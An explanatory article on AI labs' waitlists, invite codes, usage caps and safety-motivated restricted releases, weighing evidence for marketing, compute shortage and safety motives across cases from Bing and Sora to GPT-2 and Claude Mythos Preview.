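The difference in the shooting game was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and at least one attempt to repeat the aggression finding has failed. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, with mixed results. For the aggression study, FORRT's *The Dark Side of Scarcity Promotions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports average aggression scores of 0.33 after a scarcity promotion and 0.32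 after an ordinary one, a difference well within chance. The journal published a correction to the audit in 2022, but FORRT lists the replication as failed. Customers on a waitlist are probably more likely to switch to a competitor than to become aggressive.

A shortage should do less to make buyers want a product if they suspect the seller contrived it. A half-empty shelf is some evidence that a product is good if other shoppers bought the rest, but not if the shop left it that way on purpose. Kristofferson and colleagues cite research consistent with this, in which people rated a scarce product more highly when it was in short supply because it was popular than when the shop had accidentally failed to restock it. But an accidental shortage is different from a contrived one, and Barton and colleagues say researchers have paid relatively little attention to what buyers believe causes scarcity.

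Some buyers don't seem to mind an artificial shortage. Collectors still compete for Nike's limited editions, which are scarce by design. Hamilton and Hosany also cite research suggesting that shoppers who think a retailer has created scarcity deliberately may compete harder, or even hide and hoard goods. Suspecting that a shortage is deliberate may therefore matter less to buyers who want something rare than to those who want something good.

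Scarcity may attract buyers more when there is a believable reason for the restriction. *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* found that time-limited online offers did not consistently do better than identical offers without a time limit. The time-limited offers were more likely to attract interest when something outside the seller's control, such as a birthday or a change of season, explained the deadline. A safety reason for restricting a model might have a similar effect on people who believe it, whether or not the lab intended this, but this is a guess because a time limit is a rather different kind of restriction.

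### From consumer goods to AI models

Shortages probably do less to make buyers want frontier models than wine or designer shoes. A collector can own something that few others will ever have, but once a lab opens access, subscribers all get much the same service. Other people also usually can't see which model someone uses. Early access is a partial exception, because users can publish what they have done with a new model while others are still waiting.

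The meta-analysis by Barton and colleagues gives conflicting predictions for a model that people use mainly for work. Its averages for practical products suggest that signs of high demand would make such a model more attractive and that limited supply would have almost no effect. But choosing an AI supplier can be an important decision for a company, and the averages for important purchases show the opposite pattern. Scarcity also had about twice as large an effect for unfamiliar brands as for familiar ones (0.41 against 0.21), so a new AI company would probably gain more from a waitlist than OpenAI would.

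Much of the labs' revenue comes from businesses, which can often test a model on their own work before committing much money. Kristofferson and colleagues cite evidence that buyers who know little about their options rely more on what other people choose. A company that has measured how often two models complete its tasks correctly has less reason to do so. During a preview, a company without access can neither test nor buy the model, so the lab gains only if it opens access before the company settles on a competitor.

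AI shortages are also often brief. Okhunjanov and colleagues distinguish cult wines, which remain scarce for years, from toys such as the Cabbage Patch Kids dolls that sold out before Christmas 1983. People who expect a shortage to end soon are more sensitive to price because they can wait. A preview that lasts a few weeks is more like the doll shortage than the wine shortage, so the wine study offers little guidance on its effects.

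A long waitlist does not show that the wait created demand, because many of the same people might have subscribed immediately if the lab had let them. Joining is also usually free, so it is closer to a stated intention than to a purchase. A lab could measure the effect directly by randomly choosing which applicants to admit at once and which to make wait, then comparing how many in each group became paying customers. The experiment would also show how many people gave up or went to a competitor during the wait.

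## Which AI waitlists were marketing, and which were queues for computing capacity?

Google launched Gmail on April 1, 2004, with a gigabyte of free storage per account, about 500 times what Microsoft's Hotmail offered. The service ran on 300 old computers that nobody else at Google wanted. Its creator, Paul Buchheit, recalled that they could support only 10,000 users (Liedtke, 2024, *A 20-year email revolution that began on April Fool's Day*). Google gave accounts to 1,000 outsiders and let each invite a couple of friends (McCracken, 2014, *How Gmail Happened*).

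Gmail invitations soon sold on eBay for $150 or more, and at one point for $250. Georges Harik, who ran most of Google's new products at the time, told McCracken that the limited launch made everyone want Gmail more. Harik said people praised it as one of the best marketing decisions in the history of technology, "but it was a little bit unintentional". Buchheit thought Gmail could have grown a lot more in its first year with more resources.

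Buchheit's team really was short of machines, but Google could have avoided the shortage. Colleagues had been reluctant to hand over machines for a service they didn't expect to launch. Google also kept the invitation system until February 2007, long after it could have replaced 300 old computers. It did let each user send more and more invitations over that time. Google may have kept the system partly for the prestige, but the people who built Gmail don't say so.

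### Jumping the queue for the new Bing

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of Bing, built on an upgraded version of the technology behind ChatGPT. Most people had to join a waitlist. They could get access sooner by making Bing their default search engine and installing the Bing app, according to The Express Tribune's *How to get Microsoft's new AI-enhanced Bing* (2023). Making Microsoft's Edge their default browser also helped. More than a million people signed up within 48 hours, and Microsoft later put the number at "multiple millions", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet*.

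A shortage of servers could explain the queue, but not why Microsoft ordered it this way. Someone who makes Bing their default search engine uses at least as much computing capacity as someone who doesn't, and probably more. A company that cared only about its servers would have let people in by date or at random. Microsoft's rule makes sense if the company wanted people to adopt its other products. The rule seems to have worked, since TechRadar's *Still on the waitlist for ChatGPT-powered Bing* credits the rule with the Bing app's brief rise to the top of Apple's App Store.

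In effect, Microsoft gave people places near the front of the queue in exchange for changing their habits. A search engine that sells advertising can profit from those habits. Thurrott's *Oh, Bing* complained at the time that "Microsoft defaults" were designed to increase the use of Microsoft's services and show people its advertisements.

OnMSFT reported that on March 6 Microsoft also offered to let 100 people skip the line, chosen at random from those who publicly replied with the first question they would ask Bing. Admitting 100 people from a list of millions would barely have shortened the queue, but the contest would have produced plenty of free publicity.

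This is strong evidence that Microsoft used the queue for marketing, but much weaker evidence that it created the queue for that purpose. Microsoft had other reasons to go slowly. According to Fortune (2023), it had made major fixes to the chatbot's erratic behaviour less than a week before it extended the preview to phones on February 22, still with a waitlist. *Try your luck and sign up for the new Bing* (Okemwa, 2023) reported that the waitlist appeared to have gone by mid-March. If Microsoft had been prolonging the queue to increase app downloads, we might expect it to have lasted longer than five weeks.

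### Manus and the $7,000 invite code

Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, can carry out tasks such as booking travel or analysing stocks. The company released a demonstration video on March 5, 2025, and admitted only people with an invite code. KrASIA reported that codes resold for as much as RMB 50,000 ($7,000), and TechNode (2025) later reported prices of up to RMB 100,000 ($13,900). A typical code may have sold for much less.

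Critics dismissed the excitement as a "marketing frenzy". Zhang Tao, a partner at the company, replied on March 6 that it had "never allocated any budget for marketing" and that it used invitations purely because of "server capacity limitations". The lack of a marketing budget is a poor defence because a company can promote itself without one. Manus had given early access to several tech influencers, and interest in China took off after they shared their impressions.

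The second claim is more convincing. According to The Information, Manus paid Anthropic an average of $2 per task to use its models while charging users nothing. Manus limited invitations to keep costs down, and said it had 2 million people on its waiting list. If it had let them all in and each had run one task a day, it would have paid Anthropic $4 million a day, or nearly $1.5 billion a year.

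The Information considered operating costs a more important limit on Manus than server capacity. Manus could have reduced the shortage by charging for tasks, since anyone willing to spend thousands of dollars on an invitation code would presumably have paid a few dollars to use the product. By giving the product away, Manus created much of the excess demand itself, perhaps to attract attention. But few startups could have afforded to serve everyone for free.

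Manus opened registration to everyone on May 13, about ten weeks after the video. Each new user received 1,000 points, enough for three tasks at 300 points each, plus one free task a day. The company switched from limiting who could use Manus to limiting how much each person could use it. This suggests it was concerned about costs, though at $2 each, a free daily task for every user could still have been ruinous. The company must have expected cheaper tasks, more funding, or users who didn't come back every day.

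### Four invitations for every Sora user

OpenAI's Sora app let people make short AI videos, put themselves and their friends in them, and scroll through other people's. It launched on iPhones in the United States and Canada on September 30, 2025. New users needed an invitation "to make sure you come in with your friends", according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). On the same day, OpenAI's *Sora 2 system card* listed "limited invitations" as part of its approach to safety. OpenAI mentioned computing capacity as a limit on how many videos people could make, not as the reason for the invitations.

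The invitations were poorly designed for limiting user numbers. 404 Media's *People Are Farming and Selling Sora 2 Invite Codes on eBay* found that each new account came with four more codes. If everyone used all four, one user would bring in four others, they would bring in 16, and the tenth round alone would add more than a million people. OpenAI could have slowed this growth by no longer issuing codes if its servers had become overloaded. But the codes also gave every user a way to recruit friends, which is valuable to a social app that is dull without them.

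Invite codes were cheap because so many were in circulation. 404 Media bought one for $12 and counted about 30 completed sales on eBay. A seller could use one of the four codes to open another account, sell the other three, and repeat the process. Gulf News' *Why OpenAI’s Sora invite codes are in high demand* described a thriving resale market, although OpenAI had warned people not to buy from unauthorised sellers.

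Sora's early download figures are unclear. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said the app had passed a million downloads in less than five days, faster than ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT*. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated only 627,000 iPhone downloads in the first seven days, against 606,000 for ChatGPT's app, according to Storyboard18's *Sora’s first-week downloads rival ChatGPT’s iOS launch, despite invite-only rollout* (2025). If both were counting the same downloads, at least one figure is wrong. OpenAI had better data than Appfigures but also more reason to publicise a high number.

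Even an accurate download count would have overstated how many people were using Sora, because anyone could download the app and then wait for access. OpenAI later dropped the invitation requirement for a limited time in four countries, according to Tom's Guide's *Sora 2 is now available without an invite*. The Decoder reported that the app reached about a million users but soon fell to around 500,000. OpenAI closed the app in April 2026.

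Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that Sora was using significant compute when all the frontier companies were short of it. Capacity may therefore have influenced the invitation system, even though OpenAI didn't say so at the launch.

OpenAI had dealt with an earlier shortage much more quietly. In April 2025 it ran out of capacity for video generation. In a notice on its status page, *New users may experience temporary delays in video generation capabilities* (2025), it told new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, that they would have to wait "on the order of weeks". The delay ended three weeks later. OpenAI gave out no codes to share and did not announce how many people were waiting.

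### What it costs to run a large model

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips perform roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight the model uses. If a model uses a trillion weights per token, processing a million tokens takes about 2 quintillion operations (a 2 followed by 18 zeros). A chip that averages 3 quadrillion operations a second would take about 11 minutes, which would cost about 65 cents if the chip costs $3.50 an hour to run.

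That is roughly the cost of processing a long prompt. Generating an answer costs more, because the chips can process a prompt's tokens together but have to generate the answer one token at a time, and they spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. The provider also has to pay for enough chips to cover the busiest hours, even if some sit idle at night.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on February 27, 2025, shows how a large model can strain a company's computing capacity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". Developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it immediately, but Plus subscribers had to wait a week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run most AI models, and would add tens of thousands the following week, according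 to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025).

OpenAI's prices for developers make this explanation believable. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million tokens of output, compared with $2.50 and $10 for the earlier GPT-4o. At these prices, a message sent with 2,000 tokens of earlier conversation and answered with a 1,000-token reply would cost 30 cents with GPT-4.5 and 1.5 cents with GPT-4o. A $20 monthly subscription would cover about 67 such exchanges with GPT-4.5, or a little over two a day, compared with more than 1,300 a month with GPT-4o.

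When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it told developers it wasn't sure it would keep offering them such a "compute-intensive" model, and it later withdrew the model from them to "prioritize building future models", as Ammon News reported. If GPT-4.5 had been cheap to run, OpenAI would have been giving up very profitable sales. These decisions are better evidence of high running costs than the model's high price, since a company might charge a lot just to make a model seem special.

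The order of access also fits a capacity shortage, since developers paid for every token while Plus subscribers paid a flat fee. But early access may also have been marketing, since it gave Plus subscribers a reason to upgrade to Pro.

### Why labs run short, and why they cap usage

Altman said that being short of GPUs "isn't how we want to operate" but that surges in growth were hard to predict (Kowatek, 2025). Predicting them is especially hard because labs have to order computers early. Building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026), and a lab's revenue can change greatly in that time. Amodei said in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel) that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025.

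Suppose a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue is ordering the compute it will use in two years. Its revenue will reach $1 trillion by then if it grows tenfold a year, but only $250 billion if it grows fivefold. If the lab commits to spending $1 trillion a year on compute and revenue grows fivefold, it will owe four times its revenue. If it plans for $250 billion and demand reaches $1 trillion, it will survive but have to turn away about three-quarters of the business.

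Amodei used similar figures to explain Anthropic's caution. A lab that plans this cautiously should expect to run short of computing capacity whenever business is better than it assumed. The shortage is in a sense self-inflicted, because the lab could have avoided it by taking more risk, but it isn't meant to impress customers.

A lab that runs short of computing capacity still has to decide whether to raise prices or ration. Anthropic's main problem in 2025 was that a few subscribers used far more than the rest. In July it announced weekly limits, starting August 28, on top of its existing five-hour ones. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said that some people were running Claude Code, its programming tool, around the clock, and that one had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. If that means at least $20,000, the customer used at least a hundred times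 what they paid. In an email to subscribers that thebestmoshe (2025) posted on Hacker News in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic also blamed people who shared accounts or resold access. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of users.

Raising the subscription price is a poor solution to this problem. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $200 a month each, and 95 of them cost the company $50 each while the other five cost $4,000 each. The company takes in $20,000 and spends $24,750. To cover its costs, it would have to charge $247.50, and the light users, who get the least from the service, would leave first. If 47 of them left, the remaining 53 subscribers would each have to pay about $423, which would drive away more light users. If the company instead capped each heavy user at $1,000 worth of usage, its costs would fall to $9,750 and the other 95 subscribers would notice nothing.

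Anthropic did use prices to ration, but only for extra usage. Subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan, could buy more usage at the standard rates for developers, according to TechBriefly (2025), so people who badly needed more could pay for it. Some economic theories of rationing suggest that steady subscription prices may also help to keep loyal customers.

Unlike a monthly fee, caps can also give subscribers a reason to avoid the busiest hours. If twice as many people use a model at noon as at midnight, the lab needs enough computers for noon. When Anthropic began counting use more strictly at peak times in March 2026, subscribers could make their allowance last longer by moving some work to the evening.

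Anthropic's limits seem to reflect a real shortage of computing capacity. TechBriefly reported that Claude Code had at least seven partial or major outages in the month before Anthropic announced the limits in 2025, and a company trying to make its product look desirable would probably not want repeated outages for paying customers. Anthropic also played down the limits. A spokesperson said that "most users won't notice a difference", though she also mentioned "unprecedented demand".

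### What separated the cases

All these companies had limited computing capacity or money, and most got some publicity from the scarcity. The evidence for each motive varies considerably by case.

| Launch or limit | Evidence of a real shortage | Evidence of marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2004 | 300 old computers for the whole service | Invitations for nearly three years |
| New Bing, 2023 | Over a million sign-ups in two days | Priority for people who adopted Microsoft's products, and a public contest for places |
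| Manus, 2025 | A cost of about $2 for each free task | Early access for influencers |
| Sora app, 2025 | Heavy use of compute while OpenAI was short of it | Four codes for each new user |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | Very high running costs, and a wait that was to end when more chips arrived | A week's head start for the most expensive subscription |
| Claude limits, 2025 | Repeated outages, and limits aimed at the heaviest users | Very little |

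The most useful evidence was who got access first and what they had to do for it. Microsoft rewarded people for adopting its products and OpenAI gave Sora users codes to hand out, neither of which saved computing capacity. The restrictions on GPT-4.5 and Claude mainly affected people whose use cost a lot compared with what they paid. Manus is harder to classify, because it gave its product away and picked influencers as early users, but letting everyone in would have been enormously expensive.

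Resale prices are a poor guide to why a company limited access. Manus codes and Gmail invitations sold for far more than Sora codes, yet the evidence of a real shortage at launch is stronger for Manus and Gmail. A high resale price shows only that many people want a product and few can get it.

Whether a company talks publicly about a shortage doesn't settle the question either. Manus announced the length of its waiting list on X, and Altman said OpenAI was "growing a lot" in his message about running out of GPUs. Both shortages were probably real, so a queue can result from limited capacity and also serve as advertising.

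## Did the early releases held back for safety bear out their reasons?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and withheld the full version, saying that people might misuse it. A lack of computing capacity can't have been the reason, because AI researchers normally published their models for anyone to download and run on their own computers. OpenAI also cited safety when it restricted DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022 and Sora, a video generator, in 2024. It ran both on its own machines, so a lack of capacity could have played a part.

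### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity-seeking

GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given the start of a news story, it could often write a plausible continuation, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. So it released only a much smaller version and withheld the training code and data. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement.

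OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the implications.

At that point OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release, published a second version, and shared the two larger ones with selected partners in AI and security.

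| Release in 2019 | Weights | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, which OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

Many researchers dismissed the February announcement as a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance and given some news outlets limited access to a demonstration version, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote in a tweet quoted in The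 Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*.

The Next Web argued that OpenAI had manipulated the press, intentionally or not, by sending journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models in general. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they weren't completely sure GPT-2 was safe, but didn't know it to be dangerous. By then, dozens of outlets had reported that the model was too dangerous to release.

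OpenAI clearly wanted attention, but this doesn't show that it was insincere about the danger. It said it wanted a debate about when researchers should publish their models, and a debate needs publicity. Leaving out researchers is harder to explain, because they were best able to judge the danger and OpenAI hoped to change their publishing habits.

### Copies of GPT-2, and a delay that continued anyway

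By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. None had yet published a copy of the full-sized model. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one before the end of the month. They and their colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to replicate.

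Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later suspected that fewer people would have replicated the model if OpenAI had released it without delay. In *Import AI 375* (2024), he wrote that researchers saw OpenAI break with the normal practice of publishing and wanted to "prove us wrong".

OpenAI still held back its own full version until November. It acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan in order to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". The last two months of the delay therefore did little to keep people from getting this kind of model, and make more sense as a rehearsal for releasing models that might be more dangerous.

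Clark had already defended the release in those terms in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release might set a useful precedent, though it had not been very useful in itself because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of a similar model, liked the idea but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

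### What OpenAI learned, and why little misuse is hard to interpret

Research during the delay gave some support to OpenAI's concerns. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked some of the better GPT-2 articles for the test. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

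OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would catch 95 of those 100 but also flag 495 genuine articles. OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful.

Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on such detectors more than it slowed copying, because the best tool for recognising a model's text is the model itself. OpenAI had partly addressed this in May by publishing about 250,000 samples from each version, but researchers outside its partnerships still couldn't experiment with the full model.

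By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no instances of it and no code written for the purpose. There are at least three possible explanations:

- GPT-2 was never very useful to spammers and propagandists, in which case OpenAI had overstated the danger.
- The delay prevented misuse, either by keeping the best version from people who would have misused it or by giving others time to prepare.
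- People were misusing GPT-2 without OpenAI noticing, which is possible because convincing fake text is hard to detect.

Events after the full release help to separate the first two. If the delay had been preventing much misuse, misuse should have risen once anyone could download the model, unless defences had improved by then. Defences were still weak, since OpenAI's detector fell well short of the accuracy the company considered necessary. Yet Clark recalls that most of the misuse OpenAI predicted involved much better systems released far later, though all of it did eventually happen.

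The credibility scores also suggest that the last stage of the delay brought no large benefit. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the version OpenAI published in August, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model. If spammers had little use for the August version, they would probably have had little use for the full one. The danger in 2019 was therefore probably smaller than OpenAI feared, although some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

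Clark thinks OpenAI went wrong partly by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Few malicious groups were as skilled, and misuse became common only when chatbots and similar tools made the technology easy to use. He also concedes that OpenAI ran too few experiments. It had tested whether people could tell fake news articles from real ones, for example, but not whether GPT-2 could impersonate someone online.

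A precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. If a lab sees a one-in-ten chance of serious misuse, the misuse probably won't happen, but waiting nine months may still be worth it if the delay has few downsides and could prevent some of the harm.

People who worked on the GPT-2 release now disagree about what it showed. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave GPT-2 as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and attributed that caution to an old belief that AI would become powerful in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, replied that this belief had played no part in the decision. According to Nolan, he said many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. He also worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which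 a lab would keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

### What ended the DALL-E 2 waitlist

OpenAI first gave DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022, and then admitted about 1,000 people a week. At that rate, admitting a million people would have taken 19 years. On July 20 it announced that it would invite a million people from the waitlist "over the coming weeks". Each would get free credits every month and could buy 115 more for $15, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

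On September 28 OpenAI removed the waitlist. It said in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that learning from real use had improved its safety systems, "making wider availability possible today". It had made its filters better at rejecting requests for sexual and violent images, and had developed new ways to detect and stop misuse. The announcement includes no figures for how often the filters failed before or after these changes, so an outsider could not tell whether September was the right time to open access.

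Money seems to explain the largest change better than safeguards do. In its own timeline, OpenAI says that introducing prices "enabled onboarding over 1 million users". A million people using DALL-E 2 for free would have been expensive. Better filters may also have made OpenAI more comfortable admitting more people, but it is hard to believe they alone justified going from 1,000 people a week to a million within weeks or months.

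Capacity is a less convincing explanation for the timing of the final step. When the waitlist ended, 1.5 million people were making 2 million images a day. Five weeks later both numbers had doubled, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). OpenAI therefore either had plenty of spare capacity in late September or could add it quickly. If it had spare capacity, the waitlist was keeping out people OpenAI could have served.

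Competition had also increased. In August, Stability AI began offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on computers it controlled, and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Anyone could then run the model without the company's supervision. A commenter quoted in the blog post *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) thought OpenAI had "missed the boat" with a service that had no equal when it launched.

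A rival's release gives a lab a commercial reason to end a waitlist, but it can also weaken the safety reason for having one. Once people can download an unrestricted image generator, keeping them away from a filtered one prevents less harm. OpenAI reasoned this way in May 2019, when it considered other groups' ability to build models similar to GPT-2 in deciding what to publish. So even if Stable Diffusion prompted OpenAI to drop the waitlist, that would not show its earlier caution was insincere.

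The danger was real. Clark wrote that abuse of synthetic images rose after simple tools, including Stable Diffusion, became available. But OpenAI's waitlist could limit misuse only of OpenAI's own model. Cost probably limited how quickly OpenAI widened access until July, while safeguards and competition are both plausible reasons for the final step in September.

### The Sora preview and the artists' protest

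OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 with demonstration videos. It gave access to red teamers, who try to make a system produce harmful results so its developer can fix the problems, and to some artists, designers and filmmakers. A spokesperson said OpenAI had no plans to release Sora broadly any time soon because it was still working on misinformation, hateful content, bias and the labelling of AI-generated videos, according to Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024).

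OpenAI wanted the artists, unlike the red teamers, to advise it on making the model "most helpful for creative professionals", as it wrote when it introduced *Sora*. This part of the preview was openly about developing a product, though OpenAI later said that artists had also helped it decide which safeguards to work on first.

On November 26 some of the testers protested by letting the public use Sora through a page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They had not obtained the model's weights, so OpenAI could still cut off access, and the page worked for only about three hours, according to Digital Trends. They wrote in an open letter that the programme was "less about creative expression and critique, and more about PR and advertisement" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon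 Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024).

One of the protesters' two main complaints was that hundreds of artists were testing Sora without fair pay for a company worth $150 billion, with little on offer except a chance to have their films shown. The other was that OpenAI wanted to approve every video before artists published it, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The protesters said they did not object to artists using AI.

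OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that artists got free access with "no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". It required only that they use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about unpaid work, but it makes the programme look less like a serious test, since testers who don't have to report anything may not help much. The reply also leaves the complaint about approval largely unanswered. Checking videos before publication could stop harmful ones from spreading, but it would also let OpenAI hold back unflattering ones.

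The safety testing was more substantial. Red teamers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 of Sora's outputs between September and December 2024, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card*. Others had tested an earlier version that had no safeguards at the beginning of the year.

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT customers on December 9, 2024, but let only a small group of invited testers make videos of people while it watched for misuse, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). This is good evidence that OpenAI was worried about fake videos of real people, because customers would have liked the feature and withholding it did little to make Sora look desirable. OpenAI says it still restricted uploads of realistic images of people when it launched Sora's second version in September 2025.

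However, worries about fake videos of people don't fully explain why everyone else had to wait ten months, since OpenAI could perhaps have released Sora earlier with the same restriction. It also spent that time building a faster version. Even with that version, so many people tried to join that OpenAI had closed sign-ups by December 10 and reopened them by December 16, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Sora*. Computing capacity was therefore probably part of the reason for the long preview.

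### Who could check OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI alone decided who could use each model and when to give others access, and it could change the terms at any time. After the Sora protest, it suspended access for all the early testers, including those who had taken no part.

Most outsiders had no way to check how dangerous the models were. In February 2019 they could read samples that OpenAI had picked by hand, which it described as "not too unrepresentative", and experiment with a version less than a tenth the size of the full one. From May, partners chosen by OpenAI could study the larger versions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that testers wouldn't fear losing it if they published unflattering results.

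All three models received a lot of publicity, some of it from people who objected to how OpenAI was releasing them. Researchers who mocked the caution over GPT-2 helped make the model famous. The artists who accused OpenAI of using them for advertising also drew attention to Sora. While their page was working, people rushed to post clips, and one told others that "the results are incredible".

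## Why did Anthropic restrict Claude Mythos Preview?

OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 in 2019, so it lost little revenue by holding the model back. Anthropic stood to lose more in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale. Its revenue was running at $30 billion a year, according to *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), and many businesses would have paid for a better model.

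Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics suspected that the company lacked the computers to serve everyone, or that it wanted publicity before selling shares. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a comparable model with extra safeguards, to all paying customers.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

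According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company spent 24 hours checking that an early version of Mythos wouldn't damage its internal systems before staff began using it widely on February 24. Anthropic had never taken this precaution before. It had also never published a system card for a model that it wasn't making generally available.

On April 7 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. The 11 launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also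 got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic would cover up to $100 million of usage. The company also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations.

If 50 organisations shared the credits equally, each would get $2 million, enough for 16 billion output tokens. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, not to write new products.

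Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision to restrict the model did "not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It judged that these risks remained low. It expected the risk from new biological weapons to stay low even with a general release, though it was quite uncertain about this. The case for the restriction therefore rested mainly on the risk of cyberattacks.

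Anthropic's own rules didn't require the restriction. That can count in the company's favor, because it took the precaution voluntarily, or against it, because outsiders had no published rule for judging whether the precaution was necessary or when it should end.

### How much of the danger outsiders confirmed

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could turn many of them into working attacks. In one test on known flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

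Some of the evidence came from people outside the company. Willison checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw that could crash servers running the OpenBSD operating system. He found that OpenBSD had published a fix on March 25 and that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla is a better judge of flaws in its own browser than Anthropic, so this figure is harder to dismiss than Anthropic's own totals. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks.

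US officials also took the danger seriously. In late April they opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, partly because they feared misuse, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They had little reason to help Anthropic's marketing, since the Pentagon was fighting the company in court and had labelled it a risk to the military supply chain.

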